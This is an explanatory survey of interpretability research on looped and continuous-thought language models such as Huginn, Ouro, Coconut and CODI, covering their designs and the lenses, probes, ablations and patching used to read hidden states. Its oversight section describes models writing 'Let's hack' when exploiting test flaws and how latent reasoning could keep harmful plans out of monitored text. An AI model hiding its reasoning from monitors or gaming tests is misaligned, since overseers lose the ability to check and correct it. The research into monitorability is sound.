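# What interpretability research has found inside recurrent-depth and continuous-thought language models

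## What are recurrent-depth and continuous-thought models?

Recurrent-depth and continuous-thought models are language models that do part of their reasoning in hidden vectors instead of written words, which researchers call latent reasoning. A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped model, runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. A continuous-thought model feeds the vector from its last layer back into its first layer, where a word would normally go. Both modify the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

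### The ordinary transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. In the basic design, a layer adds its result to the vector it received. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Because every layer reads from the same stream and adds to it, the layers share a space of vectors, so it makes some sense to feed a late layer's output into an earlier one.

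After the last layer, an output layer $W$ turns the final hidden state $h_t$ at position $t$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

The model picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and starts again from the bottom of the stack.

In one problem from GSM8k, a collection of grade-school maths problems, John's grass grows half an inch a month. He cuts it down to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4, and each cut costs $100. The problem is to find how much he pays per year. A model trained to answer step by step writes out a chain of thought: 4 − 2 = 2 (inches of growth between cuts), 2 / 0.5 = 4 (months between cuts), 12 / 4 = 3 (cuts a year) and 100 × 3 = 300 (dollars a year).

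The reasoning steps an ordinary transformer writes out help it compute the answer as well as explain it. Within one pass, information only moves upward through a fixed number of layers, so a result that first appears near the top comes too late for the bottom layers to use. Writing the result down as a token sends it back to the bottom. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps in an ordinary transformer has to pass through the text at some point.

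A token of text can hold far less information than a hidden state, though. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts a token at about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers at 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much. These figures measure storage capacity, and a model may use only a small part of it, but the difference explains much of the appeal of keeping the reasoning in vectors.

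### Looping a block of layers: Huginn

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained the looped model that much of the later interpretability work examines. Its name is Huginn, and it has 3.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It has three parts: opening layers called the prelude, $P$; a shared block, $R$; and closing layers called the coda, $C$. For an input text $x$ and a chosen number of loops $r$, the model computes

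$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

1. The prelude's two layers turn the tokens into an encoded input $e$.
2. The starting state $s_0$ is random noise, one vector per position. It holds no information about the question.
3. On each loop, the model joins the current state and $e$ end to end. A learned matrix compresses the doubled vector back to the normal width of 5,280 numbers, and the block's four layers transform it into the next state.
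4. After $r$ loops, the coda's two layers and the output layer turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

Huginn therefore has eight distinct layers, but with 32 loops it runs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, counting repeats.

Geiping and colleagues motivate input injection, the repeated supply of $e$, by analogy with gradient descent. Gradient descent looks for the lowest point of a function by taking many small downhill steps, and it needs the data that define the function at every step. If the loop received the input only at the start, its final result would depend on its starting state. They made the starting state random for the same reason, since they wanted the block to arrive at the same result from any start. They took both ideas from earlier work on small recurrent networks.

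The researchers trained the model on 800 billion tokens of text, with extra weight on code and mathematics. They drew the number of loops at random for each training step, with a mean of 32 and a long tail of much higher counts. To save memory, they sent the error signal back through only the last eight loops. The prelude still received this signal at every step, because its output enters each of those loops.

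The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Huginn is trained only on the prediction after the final loop. The number of loops varies during training, so the coda receives states from many depths, but passes of only a few loops are rare. Training therefore does little to push the state after, say, the third loop towards a form that the coda can turn into sensible words, which matters for anyone who later tries to decode the loops.

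### Looping the whole stack: Ouro

Ouro, from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, has a simpler design. It has no prelude, no random start and no input injection. The token embeddings go into the full stack of layers $\mathcal{M}$, and the output of the stack goes straight back in as its input:

$$h^{(0)} = \mathrm{emb}(x), \qquad h^{(t)} = \mathcal{M}(h^{(t-1)}), \qquad p^{(t)} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h^{(t)})$$

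Ouro receives the question only at the start of the first loop. In later loops, it can use only the information about the question that remains in the current position's state or that attention can retrieve from other positions' states. Huginn receives a fresh copy of the question at every loop.

One Ouro model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the other has 2.6 billion in 48. Training used 7.7 trillion tokens in total. The researchers began with eight loops but cut the number to four after sudden spikes in the training loss. They made the larger model by duplicating the 24 layers partway through training.

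Ouro also has an exit gate, a small component that looks at the state after each loop and outputs a probability of stopping there. During training the model makes a next-token prediction after every loop, and the loss is a weighted sum of the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} p_\phi(t \mid x)\, \ell^{(t)} - \beta H(p_\phi)$$

Here $\ell^{(t)}$ is the prediction error after loop $t$, and $p_\phi(t \mid x)$ is the gate's probability of stopping at that loop. The entropy term $H$ rewards the gate for spreading its probability over several loops. Without it, the last loop gets more training signal, improves, and so gets still more, until the gate always stops there. In a second stage, the researchers froze the language model and trained the gate alone to continue only where another loop had lowered the error.

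Every loop of Ouro is trained directly to predict the next word, so the readable words at its second loop are partly a product of the loss function. The same observation in Huginn would need another explanation. Looped models can also reason in writing. The Ouro-Thinking versions were trained further on worked solutions and produce a written chain of thought in addition to looping.

### Adding loops to an existing model

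Pretraining a looped model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so several groups have converted ordinary models instead. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted TinyLlama, OLMo-2 and Llama-3.2 models of about 1 billion parameters each. In TinyLlama, which has 22 layers, the first four become the prelude, layers 11 to 18 become the shared block, and the last four become the coda. The researchers discard the six layers between the prelude and the shared block, which leaves about 700 million parameters outside the embedding tables. The converted model follows the same equations as Huginn, including the random start and input injection. Continued training then teaches the block to make use of repetition. The average number of loops rises gradually during this training, because early steps with few loops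 take less compute.

Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, converted the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct so that its original computation is unchanged when the block runs once. From the second loop onward, a trainable bridge brings the prelude's output back in. The first phase of training also supervised the task's intermediate steps, and a later phase graded only final answers.

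*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compares Huginn, Ouro and a retrofitted Llama with Parcae, a model with 770 million parameters. All four except Ouro use input injection.

### Feeding back a hidden state: Coconut

A looped model repeats its computation at one position in the text. A continuous-thought model adds positions. In ordinary generation, the input vector $u_{t+1}$ at the next position is the embedding of the token that the model has just chosen. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, skip the choice. Their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), uses the last hidden state directly:

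$$\text{ordinary: } u_{t+1} = e(x_{t+1}) \qquad\qquad \text{Coconut: } u_{t+1} = h_t$$

Each vector fed back in this way is called a continuous thought. A special marker after the question switches the model into this mode, and another marker switches it back to words. The researchers tried training a classifier to decide when to stop, but used a fixed number of thoughts because that worked about as well. Each thought requires one more pass through all the model's layers, and later positions can attend to it as they would to a word.

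A pretrained model has never received its own hidden states as input, so Coconut needs a curriculum. Training starts with ordinary written solutions. At stage $k$, the researchers replace the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ continuous thoughts. For arithmetic, $c$ is 2. With the grass problem, stage one replaces "4 − 2 = 2" with two thoughts and trains the model to write the other three equations and the answer. By stage three, six thoughts have replaced three equations. A last stage removes any remaining equations, so the model reads the question, produces six thoughts, and writes "300". For the logic tasks, $c$ is 1 and there are six stages, so the model also ends up using six thoughts.

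The loss is computed only on the text that comes after the thoughts. Hao and colleagues stress that this trains the thoughts to help predict that text, not to compress the deleted steps. A thought could in principle help in a way that matches no written step.

### Distilling a written chain: CODI

CODI, from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, feeds hidden states back in nearly the same way, but passes each one through a small trained network first:

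$$u_{t+1} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathrm{MLP}(h_t))$$

The larger difference is in training. CODI drops the staged curriculum and uses self-distillation, in which one model plays both teacher and student. As teacher, it learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. As student, it gets the question, produces six continuous thoughts, and then answers. The loss has three parts:

$$L = \alpha L_T + \beta L_S + \gamma D, \qquad D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \lVert a_l - b_l \rVert_1$$

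$L_T$ and $L_S$ are ordinary prediction losses for the teacher and the student. The third part, $D$, compares the teacher's hidden state $a_l$ with the student's, $b_l$, at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", and averages the difference over all $M$ layers. The training procedure treats the teacher's states as constants in this term, so minimizing $D$ moves only the student's states towards the teacher's. The idea is that the teacher's state at the colon reflects the reasoning the teacher has attended to, so a student that matches that state must have obtained the same information from its thoughts.

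CODI's training data leave out the final written step, because that step contains the answer. In the grass problem, it is 100 × 3 = 300. A teacher given this step could copy the 300, and its state at the colon would then contain little information about the reasoning.

Coconut's loss applies to the text that follows the thoughts, and CODI's loss applies to the answer and to one later hidden state, so neither training method sets a target for any individual thought.

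Soft Thinking (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) needs no training. At each reasoning step, the next input is the average of all word embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the model has just computed: $u_{t+1} = \sum_k p_t[k]\, e(k)$. If the model gives "add" 60% and "multiply" 40%, the next input is a 60/40 blend of their embeddings.

### The test tasks

Research on continuous thoughts repeatedly uses three datasets. All three have known correct intermediate steps, so researchers can check whether those steps appear in the hidden states.

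**GSM8k-Aug** is the arithmetic task. The original GSM8k has about 7,000 training problems, too few for the method in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, so Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 generate about 400,000 more and then cleaned the result. The reasoning steps are bare equations, as in the grass problem above, and the test questions are from the original GSM8k.

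**PrOntoQA**, from Saparov and He's *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022), tests reasoning through chains of category membership. The facts in a short example are that each cat is a carnivore, that no carnivore is herbivorous, and that Fae is a cat, along with some irrelevant facts. The model must decide whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true or false. A program generates a small hierarchy of categories, moves up it to build a proof, and translates the proof into sentences. The version that Coconut uses has invented words such as "yumpus", so a model can't answer using facts about cats from its training data.

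**ProsQA** is Hao and colleagues' harder variant, which replaces the simple hierarchy with a branching graph. One example question is whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The solution runs from Tom to terpus to brimpus to lempus, but every terpus is also a fompus, a gerpus and a lorpus, and nothing at that point shows which branch leads to the answer. The graphs average 23 nodes and 36 links, and the shortest solution averages 3.8 steps. The task is suited to testing for superposition, the hypothesized ability of one continuous thought to hold several branches at once.

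Both logic tasks have two possible answers, so a guess is right half the time. An arithmetic answer can be any number, so a correct answer is stronger evidence that the model did some calculation.

### Model sizes and the concern about oversight

Most of the models in this research have between 0.1 and 4 billion parameters, while the largest deployed language models have hundreds of billions. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, for instance, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) train Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses models as large as Qwen3-4B. A few studies use larger models. *SIM-CoT* (2025), which builds on CODI, includes an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and Soft Thinking, which needs no training, runs on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

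Researchers study such small models partly because they worry about larger ones. Developers and safety researchers use written chains of thought to supervise AI systems. An automated monitor can read the reasoning and flag or block an action, and models that exploit a flaw in a test have at times written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why this works. Models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and on hard enough tasks an ordinary transformer has to, because it can only pass information from its last layer back to its first by writing text.

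Latent reasoning lets a model carry intermediate results forward without writing them as text. Coconut passes a result from the last layer back to the first, and a looped block does something similar within a single position. If such models became capable enough to plan something harmful, the plan might never appear in text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning is an imperfect safeguard, because it can be incomplete and some harmful acts need little reasoning. But a monitor can read it, whereas a continuous thought is a list of numbers that has to be decoded first. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers weigh the loss of a readable chain of thought before adopting an architecture without one, and that they explain the decision in the system card, the safety document released with a model.

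## How are hidden states read and tested?

Researchers read a hidden state by translating it into words or into the answer to a chosen question. They test it by changing it and checking whether the output changes. Most of the tools for doing this come from work on ordinary transformers, and some of their assumptions hold less well when the same layer runs many times or a vector takes the place of a word.

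### The logit lens

The logit lens dates from 2020. It applies the output layer $W$, which normally reads only the final hidden state, to an earlier one. In an ordinary transformer with $L$ layers, the final state is an earlier state plus the results $F_k$ that the later layers add to the residual stream:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)$$

The lens leaves out the sum:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

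Norm rescales the hidden state just before the output layer, and the softmax follows as usual. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively* that decoding an intermediate hidden state this way assumes the remaining layers contribute zero. The method works reasonably well in GPT-2, where the decoded guesses move gradually towards the final prediction.

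It works much less well elsewhere. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M the lens's top guess is often just the input token, in more than half the layers. They also measured a bias towards certain words, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This number describes how far a distribution $Q$ is from a reference distribution $P$:

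$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The KL divergence between two sets of word probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, is zero when they agree and grows when $Q$ gives little probability to words that $P$ favours. Averaged over many texts, the lens's word probabilities in GPT-Neo-2.7B were 4 to 5 bits away from the model's real output in most layers. For comparison, the outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

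### A lens worked by hand

Suppose a state has two coordinates, $(x, y)$, and the vocabulary has three words. The output layer gives "three" a score of $x$, "four" a score of $y$ and "twelve" a score of $-x$. This example leaves out the normalisation. If the final state is $(0, 2)$, the scores are 0, 2 and 0, and the softmax gives "four" a probability of 79%.

Now suppose that an earlier layer holds the same information, but with every state rotated a quarter-turn clockwise. There the state is $(2, 0)$. The logit lens computes scores of 2, 0 and −2 and reads "three", with 87% probability. The state has lost nothing, but the lens is reading it along the wrong axes. A matrix that turns it back repairs the reading:

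$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

For any nonzero state and any target, some matrix maps the first to the second, so the repair is only meaningful if the same matrix also works for other inputs. For example, another input might have the final state $(2, 0)$, which decodes as "three". Its state at the earlier layer is $(0, -2)$, which the logit lens decodes as a tie between "three" and "twelve". Multiplying this earlier state by $A$ gives the correct final state, $(2, 0)$.

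If the earlier layer also shifted every state by $(1, 1)$, the first example would become $(3, 1)$. Multiplying by $A$ gives $(-1, 3)$, and adding $b = (1, -1)$ brings it back to $(0, 2)$. A matrix followed by a constant shift is an affine map.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens by fitting one such map to each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

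Training keeps the language model frozen and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average of $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_{\text{lens}})$, the divergence between the model's final output and the lens's prediction. Because the target is the model's output rather than the correct answer, training doesn't push the lens to learn facts that the model hasn't learned.

The tuned lens has much less bias than the logit lens, and its predictions are closer to the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether it relies on the same features as the model. They found the directions in the hidden state that most influenced the lens, erased each one from the model's states, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

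A tuned lens relies on an affine map being enough to translate an early state into a late one. Because it is trained to predict where the computation will end up, its typical failure is to show the final answer at a layer where the model has only the information needed to compute it. It could also miss an intermediate result that never appears in the output. Curth and colleagues chose the older logit lens for this reason. They wanted to know how close each state already was to a readable answer, not what it would become after further processing.

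### The coda lens

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought*, pass Huginn's intermediate states through its coda $C$ before they apply the output layer:

$$\mathrm{CodaLens}(s_i) = W\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(C(\mathrm{Norm}(s_i))\big)$$

The coda lens needs no extra training, but it relies on the state resembling those the coda has learned to handle. During training the coda only receives states from the end of the block, so there is little reason to trust it on states from the middle. Lu and colleagues found that the logit lens and the coda lens can give completely different words for the same state, and concluded that researchers have to check a lens layer by layer.

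The coda is also a more powerful decoder than a matrix. Its layers have attention, so they can bring in information from other positions and do some computation. If the coda lens produces the right number, the lens itself may have done part of the computation.

### Linear probes

The lenses can only produce words from the vocabulary. A linear probe answers a question that the researcher has chosen, such as which node of a graph the model has reached. The researcher collects hidden states, labels each one with the true answer, and trains a classifier

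$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

on some of them. Its accuracy on the rest shows how well a linear rule can extract the fact.

A probe may be highly accurate only because it learned the task itself. If a state preserves the whole input, a flexible enough probe can compute anything that follows from that input. Input injection makes this problem serious for Huginn.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the states of ELMo, an older language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict that. Since the tags mean nothing, the probe can only succeed by memorising them. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

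$$S = \mathrm{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A linear probe and a small neural network were almost equally accurate on the real task, at 97.2% and 97.3%. On the control task, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the neural network 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between real and control accuracy, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the neural network.

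Studies of looped models often use a simpler control, shuffled labels. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers to follow links around a ring of 16 nodes. They counted a node as decodable when selectivity reached 0.5. Their control probes never exceeded 19% accuracy, where chance is about 6%. On an untrained model, probe accuracy stayed within 0.8 percentage points of chance.

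A shuffled-label control has to rule out the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate successful states from failed ones at different positions in a written chain of thought. Success rates vary by position, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. Probes trained on the real labels still outperformed those trained on the shuffled ones.

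Selectivity reflects the hidden states as well as the probe's own ability, because control accuracy depends partly on the states. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the random-tag control task fell substantially when the states came from a randomly initialised model. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a failed probe is weak evidence of absence, since it shows only that the fact isn't linearly decodable where the researcher looked.

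### Ablation

In ablation, researchers overwrite part of the computation and check whether the answer changes. They may replace a value with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value from a different input. The most drastic ablation of a continuous-thought model removes all the thoughts. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) do this in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* by setting the number of thoughts to zero, so the model goes straight from the question to the answer.

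A finer version deletes a single direction $w$, a vector of length one that usually comes from a trained probe:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

Researchers can test whether a model needs a fact by trying to delete it from the hidden state and measuring how much accuracy drops. The test assumes that the deletion removes the fact from the state, and *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that it often doesn't. Suppose that a state stores a value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one can read the value from the second coordinate. Whether the model's accuracy drops depends on which copy the later layers use.

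Jiang found the same thing in small trained models. On a task of tracking how deeply brackets are nested, a probe was 100% accurate before its direction was deleted, and a new probe trained afterwards was also 100% accurate. A better test repeatedly trains a probe and deletes its direction until no linear probe does better than chance, then compares the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. In this test, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% when random directions were deleted. The procedure can still miss information that isn't stored linearly.

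### Early stopping

In a looped model, researchers can simply end the loop early. They stop after loop $t$ and let the rest of the model produce an answer from the state $s_t$:

$$p^{(t)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(s_t)\big)$$

Huginn passes $s_t$ through the coda before decoding it, so early stopping at the end of a loop is the same operation as the coda lens. Ouro has no coda, so early stopping there is the same as the logit lens. Prediction depth, a related measure from Belrose and colleagues, is the number of layers after which the model's top prediction no longer changes. Counting loops instead of layers gives an estimate of how many loops a question needs.

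Early stopping relies on the output layers being able to read the state from the loop where the model stops. Ouro's output layers probably can, because its training loss covers every loop. Sesodia and colleagues train each of their models with a fixed number of loops and apply the loss only after the last one. If one of these models gives a wrong answer when stopped after loop 3, it may not have computed the result yet, or the state may contain the result in a form the output layers can't read.

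### Perturbation and random directions

A perturbation leaves the state in place but pushes it in some direction $u$ with strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

A big enough push in any direction will disrupt a model, so a test of specific directions needs a comparison with random ones. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in each thought to which the loss was most sensitive, and multiplied the thought's component along them by factors from 0 to 100. They did the same with an equal number of random directions. In arithmetic, removing the sensitive component (factor 0) lowered accuracy, while removing the random one did almost nothing, which is good evidence that the sensitive directions matter. But amplifying either set changed the answers about equally often, so we can learn little about the sensitive directions from those changes.

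Random directions can also be too weak a control. Hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in most others, so a random direction usually captures little of the variation. As a stricter control, Jiang added random directions along which the states vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The two share their language and sentence structure, so a patch between them isolates the part of the computation that deals with the landmark. With the Colosseum as the clean prompt and the Louvre as the corrupted one, the procedure is as follows:

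1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one state with the saved clean version and let the model finish.

The recovery score that Aswal and colleagues use measures how far the patch brings back the clean output:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, p_{\text{patched}})}{\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, p_{\text{corrupted}})}$$

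A score of 1 is full recovery, 0 is none, and a negative score means that the patch made things worse. Suppose that the model gives these probabilities:

| Run | Rome | Paris | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Corrupted | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Patched | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With natural logarithms, the divergence of the corrupted output from the clean one is $0.8 \ln 8 + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{8} = 1.456$. The divergence of the patched output from the clean one is $0.8 \ln \tfrac{4}{3} + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.120$. The recovery is $1 - 0.120/1.456 = 0.92$.

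That score overstates the recovery. Rome's probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.6, which is 71% of the way back to 0.8. Curth and colleagues use a different score, based on the difference between the two answers' logits (their scores before the softmax), which is 0.67 here. A patch can also score well by damaging the model. If it only made the model give each city a probability of one third, the KL score would still be 0.68, because that output is closer to the clean one than a confidently wrong output is. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about the same problem with logit differences and recommend computing several metrics.

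The direction of the patch also matters. Copying a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the original was necessary. If the answer requires both components A and B, damaging either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't recover it. If either component is enough, restoring one recovers the answer, but damaging only one has no effect. A continuous thought that shares its function with five others could therefore look useless when patched alone. Aswal and colleagues also patch all the thoughts together.

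Location can make a high score trivial. Patching the last layer at the answer position always restores the answer, since nothing comes after it.

### Matched controls

The tools so far examine one model. To attribute a pattern to a particular feature, such as feeding back the hidden state, researchers also need a model without that feature. Aswal and colleagues trained one that keeps Coconut's format and curriculum but replaces the fed-back states with learned placeholder tokens. If a pattern also appears in this model, feedback can't be the cause. Another control keeps the feedback but changes the curriculum, drawing 30% of the training from other stages.

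Looped models are rarely compared with ordinary models that match them exactly. Sesodia and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of the same total depth, but the looped models had far fewer parameters and a different initialisation. Training both kinds of model identically can also make the comparison unfair. In the same study, the 32-layer ordinary model never solved the task at the learning rate that suited the looped model, but it succeeded in four out of five runs at a lower rate.

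### Decodable, used and necessary

**A fact can be decodable without being used.** If the output depends only on the first coordinate of a state and the second coordinate stores the day of the week, a probe would decode the day perfectly, but changing the day would not affect the output. Once one of the ring models of Sesodia and colleagues had passed a node, its output layer gave that node a probability of at most 10%, but probes could still decode the node for about two more loops. Information about passed nodes seems to remain in the residual stream after the output layer has stopped using it.

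**A model can use a state that a probe can't decode.** Suppose a model stores "yes" as $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$, and "no" as $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$. No straight line separates the two answers, so a linear probe fails, but a later layer could easily recover the answer by comparing the signs. One looped model in the ring experiments reached the correct node after eight hops, although hops 2 to 7 never became decodable. It may have stored them in a nonlinear form or at another position, or reached the answer without computing them.

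**A model can keep working after an ablation because another part of it compensates.** *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after one attention layer was ablated, another compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70% of the lost effect. Some of this repair may be mechanical. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that the final normalisation, which rescales what remains after the ablation, makes up for around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes some apparent repair to components that already counteract the ablated one in the intact model.

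After its continuous thoughts are removed, a model can still attend to the question and may be able to answer from it directly. If accuracy doesn't change, the thoughts weren't necessary, but they may still have shaped the answer when they were present.

### States the model never visits on its own

A more basic weakness of interventions is that an edited state may be one that real inputs never produce, so training has not prepared the model for it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with natural states that fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are on its edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other creates $(r, r)$. Each coordinate occurs in natural states, but the two never occur together, because $(r, r)$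 is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc.

An unnatural hidden state can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units, in which natural inputs of class A activate unit 1 or unit 2, and no natural input activates unit 3. When they add the average difference between the classes to a class B state, the output switches to A, but for one of the two B inputs, unit 3 causes the entire switch. The experiment would seem to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses on natural inputs. An unnatural state may also appear harmless in the contexts that a researcher tests but change the output in others.

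Moving a hidden state away from its usual values doesn't change the output if the later layers ignore the direction of the change. Zero ablation is particularly risky because a state of all zeros may not resemble a real one. Replacing a state with one from another real input is usually safer, although the new state may still be inconsistent with the other activations in the run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds that the choice of corruption method can change which components appear important.

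In a looped model, an altered state goes back through the same block on every remaining loop. The block may move the state back towards those the model normally reaches, in which case even a large intervention could have no effect on the answer. It may also move the state further away from them.

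## Does the hidden state settle, cycle or drift as the loop repeats?

In most of the looped models that researchers have measured, the hidden state settles, meaning that after enough loops, another pass through the block barely changes it. But for a small share of tokens in Huginn, the state cycles or drifts instead, and Ouro's state is still moving after more than a hundred loops. A settled state does not by itself show that the model has finished reasoning.

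### Orbits and sliders in Huginn

Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 loops, took the last state $s^*$ as an approximate end point, and plotted the distance $\lVert s_i - s^* \rVert$ for every token in a few prompts. In one prompt, a user asks for help making a bomb because someone at school "really wronged" them, and the states for the two quoted words settle especially slowly. Three identical dots later in the text settle differently from one another, so the context matters as well as the token. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, counted a Huginn token as settled once its state changed by less than 2% on every further loop. Some tokens settled before earlier ones, and settling time was only weakly correlated with position (rank correlation 0.14).

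Geiping and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to see the path each token's hidden state takes as the loop repeats. Many states go straight to a fixed point, including those for the tokens that spell "Goethe" in a trivia question about *Faust*. Others fall into an orbit, most clearly the state for the "3" in a GSM8k problem about a 3-egg omelette. The states for words such as "makes" and "thinks" often orbit too. A third group, which the researchers call sliders, drifts steadily in one direction, as the state for "wrong" in "wronged" does.

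The researchers suggest that orbits might resemble the periodic patterns in some small transformers trained on arithmetic, which represent numbers as positions on a circle and add them by rotating. They also suggest that a slider could let the model count its loops. Both ideas are guesses from the shape of the plots, since the study did not test whether stopping an orbit changes the answer.

For each token plotted, Huginn's hidden state ended in the same fixed point, orbit or drift when the loop began from up to five different random states. This rules out the explanation that an orbit was an accident of the starting state.

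### Settling, drifting and circling in a simple loop

A simplified loop shows how all three behaviours can arise:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B e$$

Here $x(t)$ is the state after $t$ loops, $e$ is the encoded input, $A$ determines how much of the old state carries over in each loop, and $B$ determines how the input enters.

Suppose the state is a single number, $A = 0.5$ and $Be = 1$. Starting from 0, the state goes 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2. Starting from 10, it goes 10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and also approaches 2. The gap to the fixed point halves on every loop, so the effect of the starting value fades. The fixed point is $x^* = Be/(1 - A)$, which depends on the input. With $Be = 3$, the state would settle at 6.

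With $A = 1$ and $Be = 1$, the state is a slider: it goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and never stops. With $A = 1$ and no input, the state stays where it started, so any change to it never fades.

Circling needs at least two numbers. Let $A$ be a quarter-turn and let the input add 2 to the first coordinate:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Be = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

From $(0,0)$ the state moves to $(2,0)$, $(2,2)$, $(0,2)$ and back to $(0,0)$. It repeats this cycle forever around the fixed point $(1,1)$, never reaching it. If $A$ also halved every vector, the state would spiral into a fixed point at $(1.6, 0.8)$.

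The spectral radius $\rho(A)$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $A$. If it is below 1, every gap eventually shrinks and the state settles, and if it is above 1, some gaps grow. The radius is exactly 1 for both the steady drift and the orbit, so it can't distinguish them alone.

### Four looped models on the same problems

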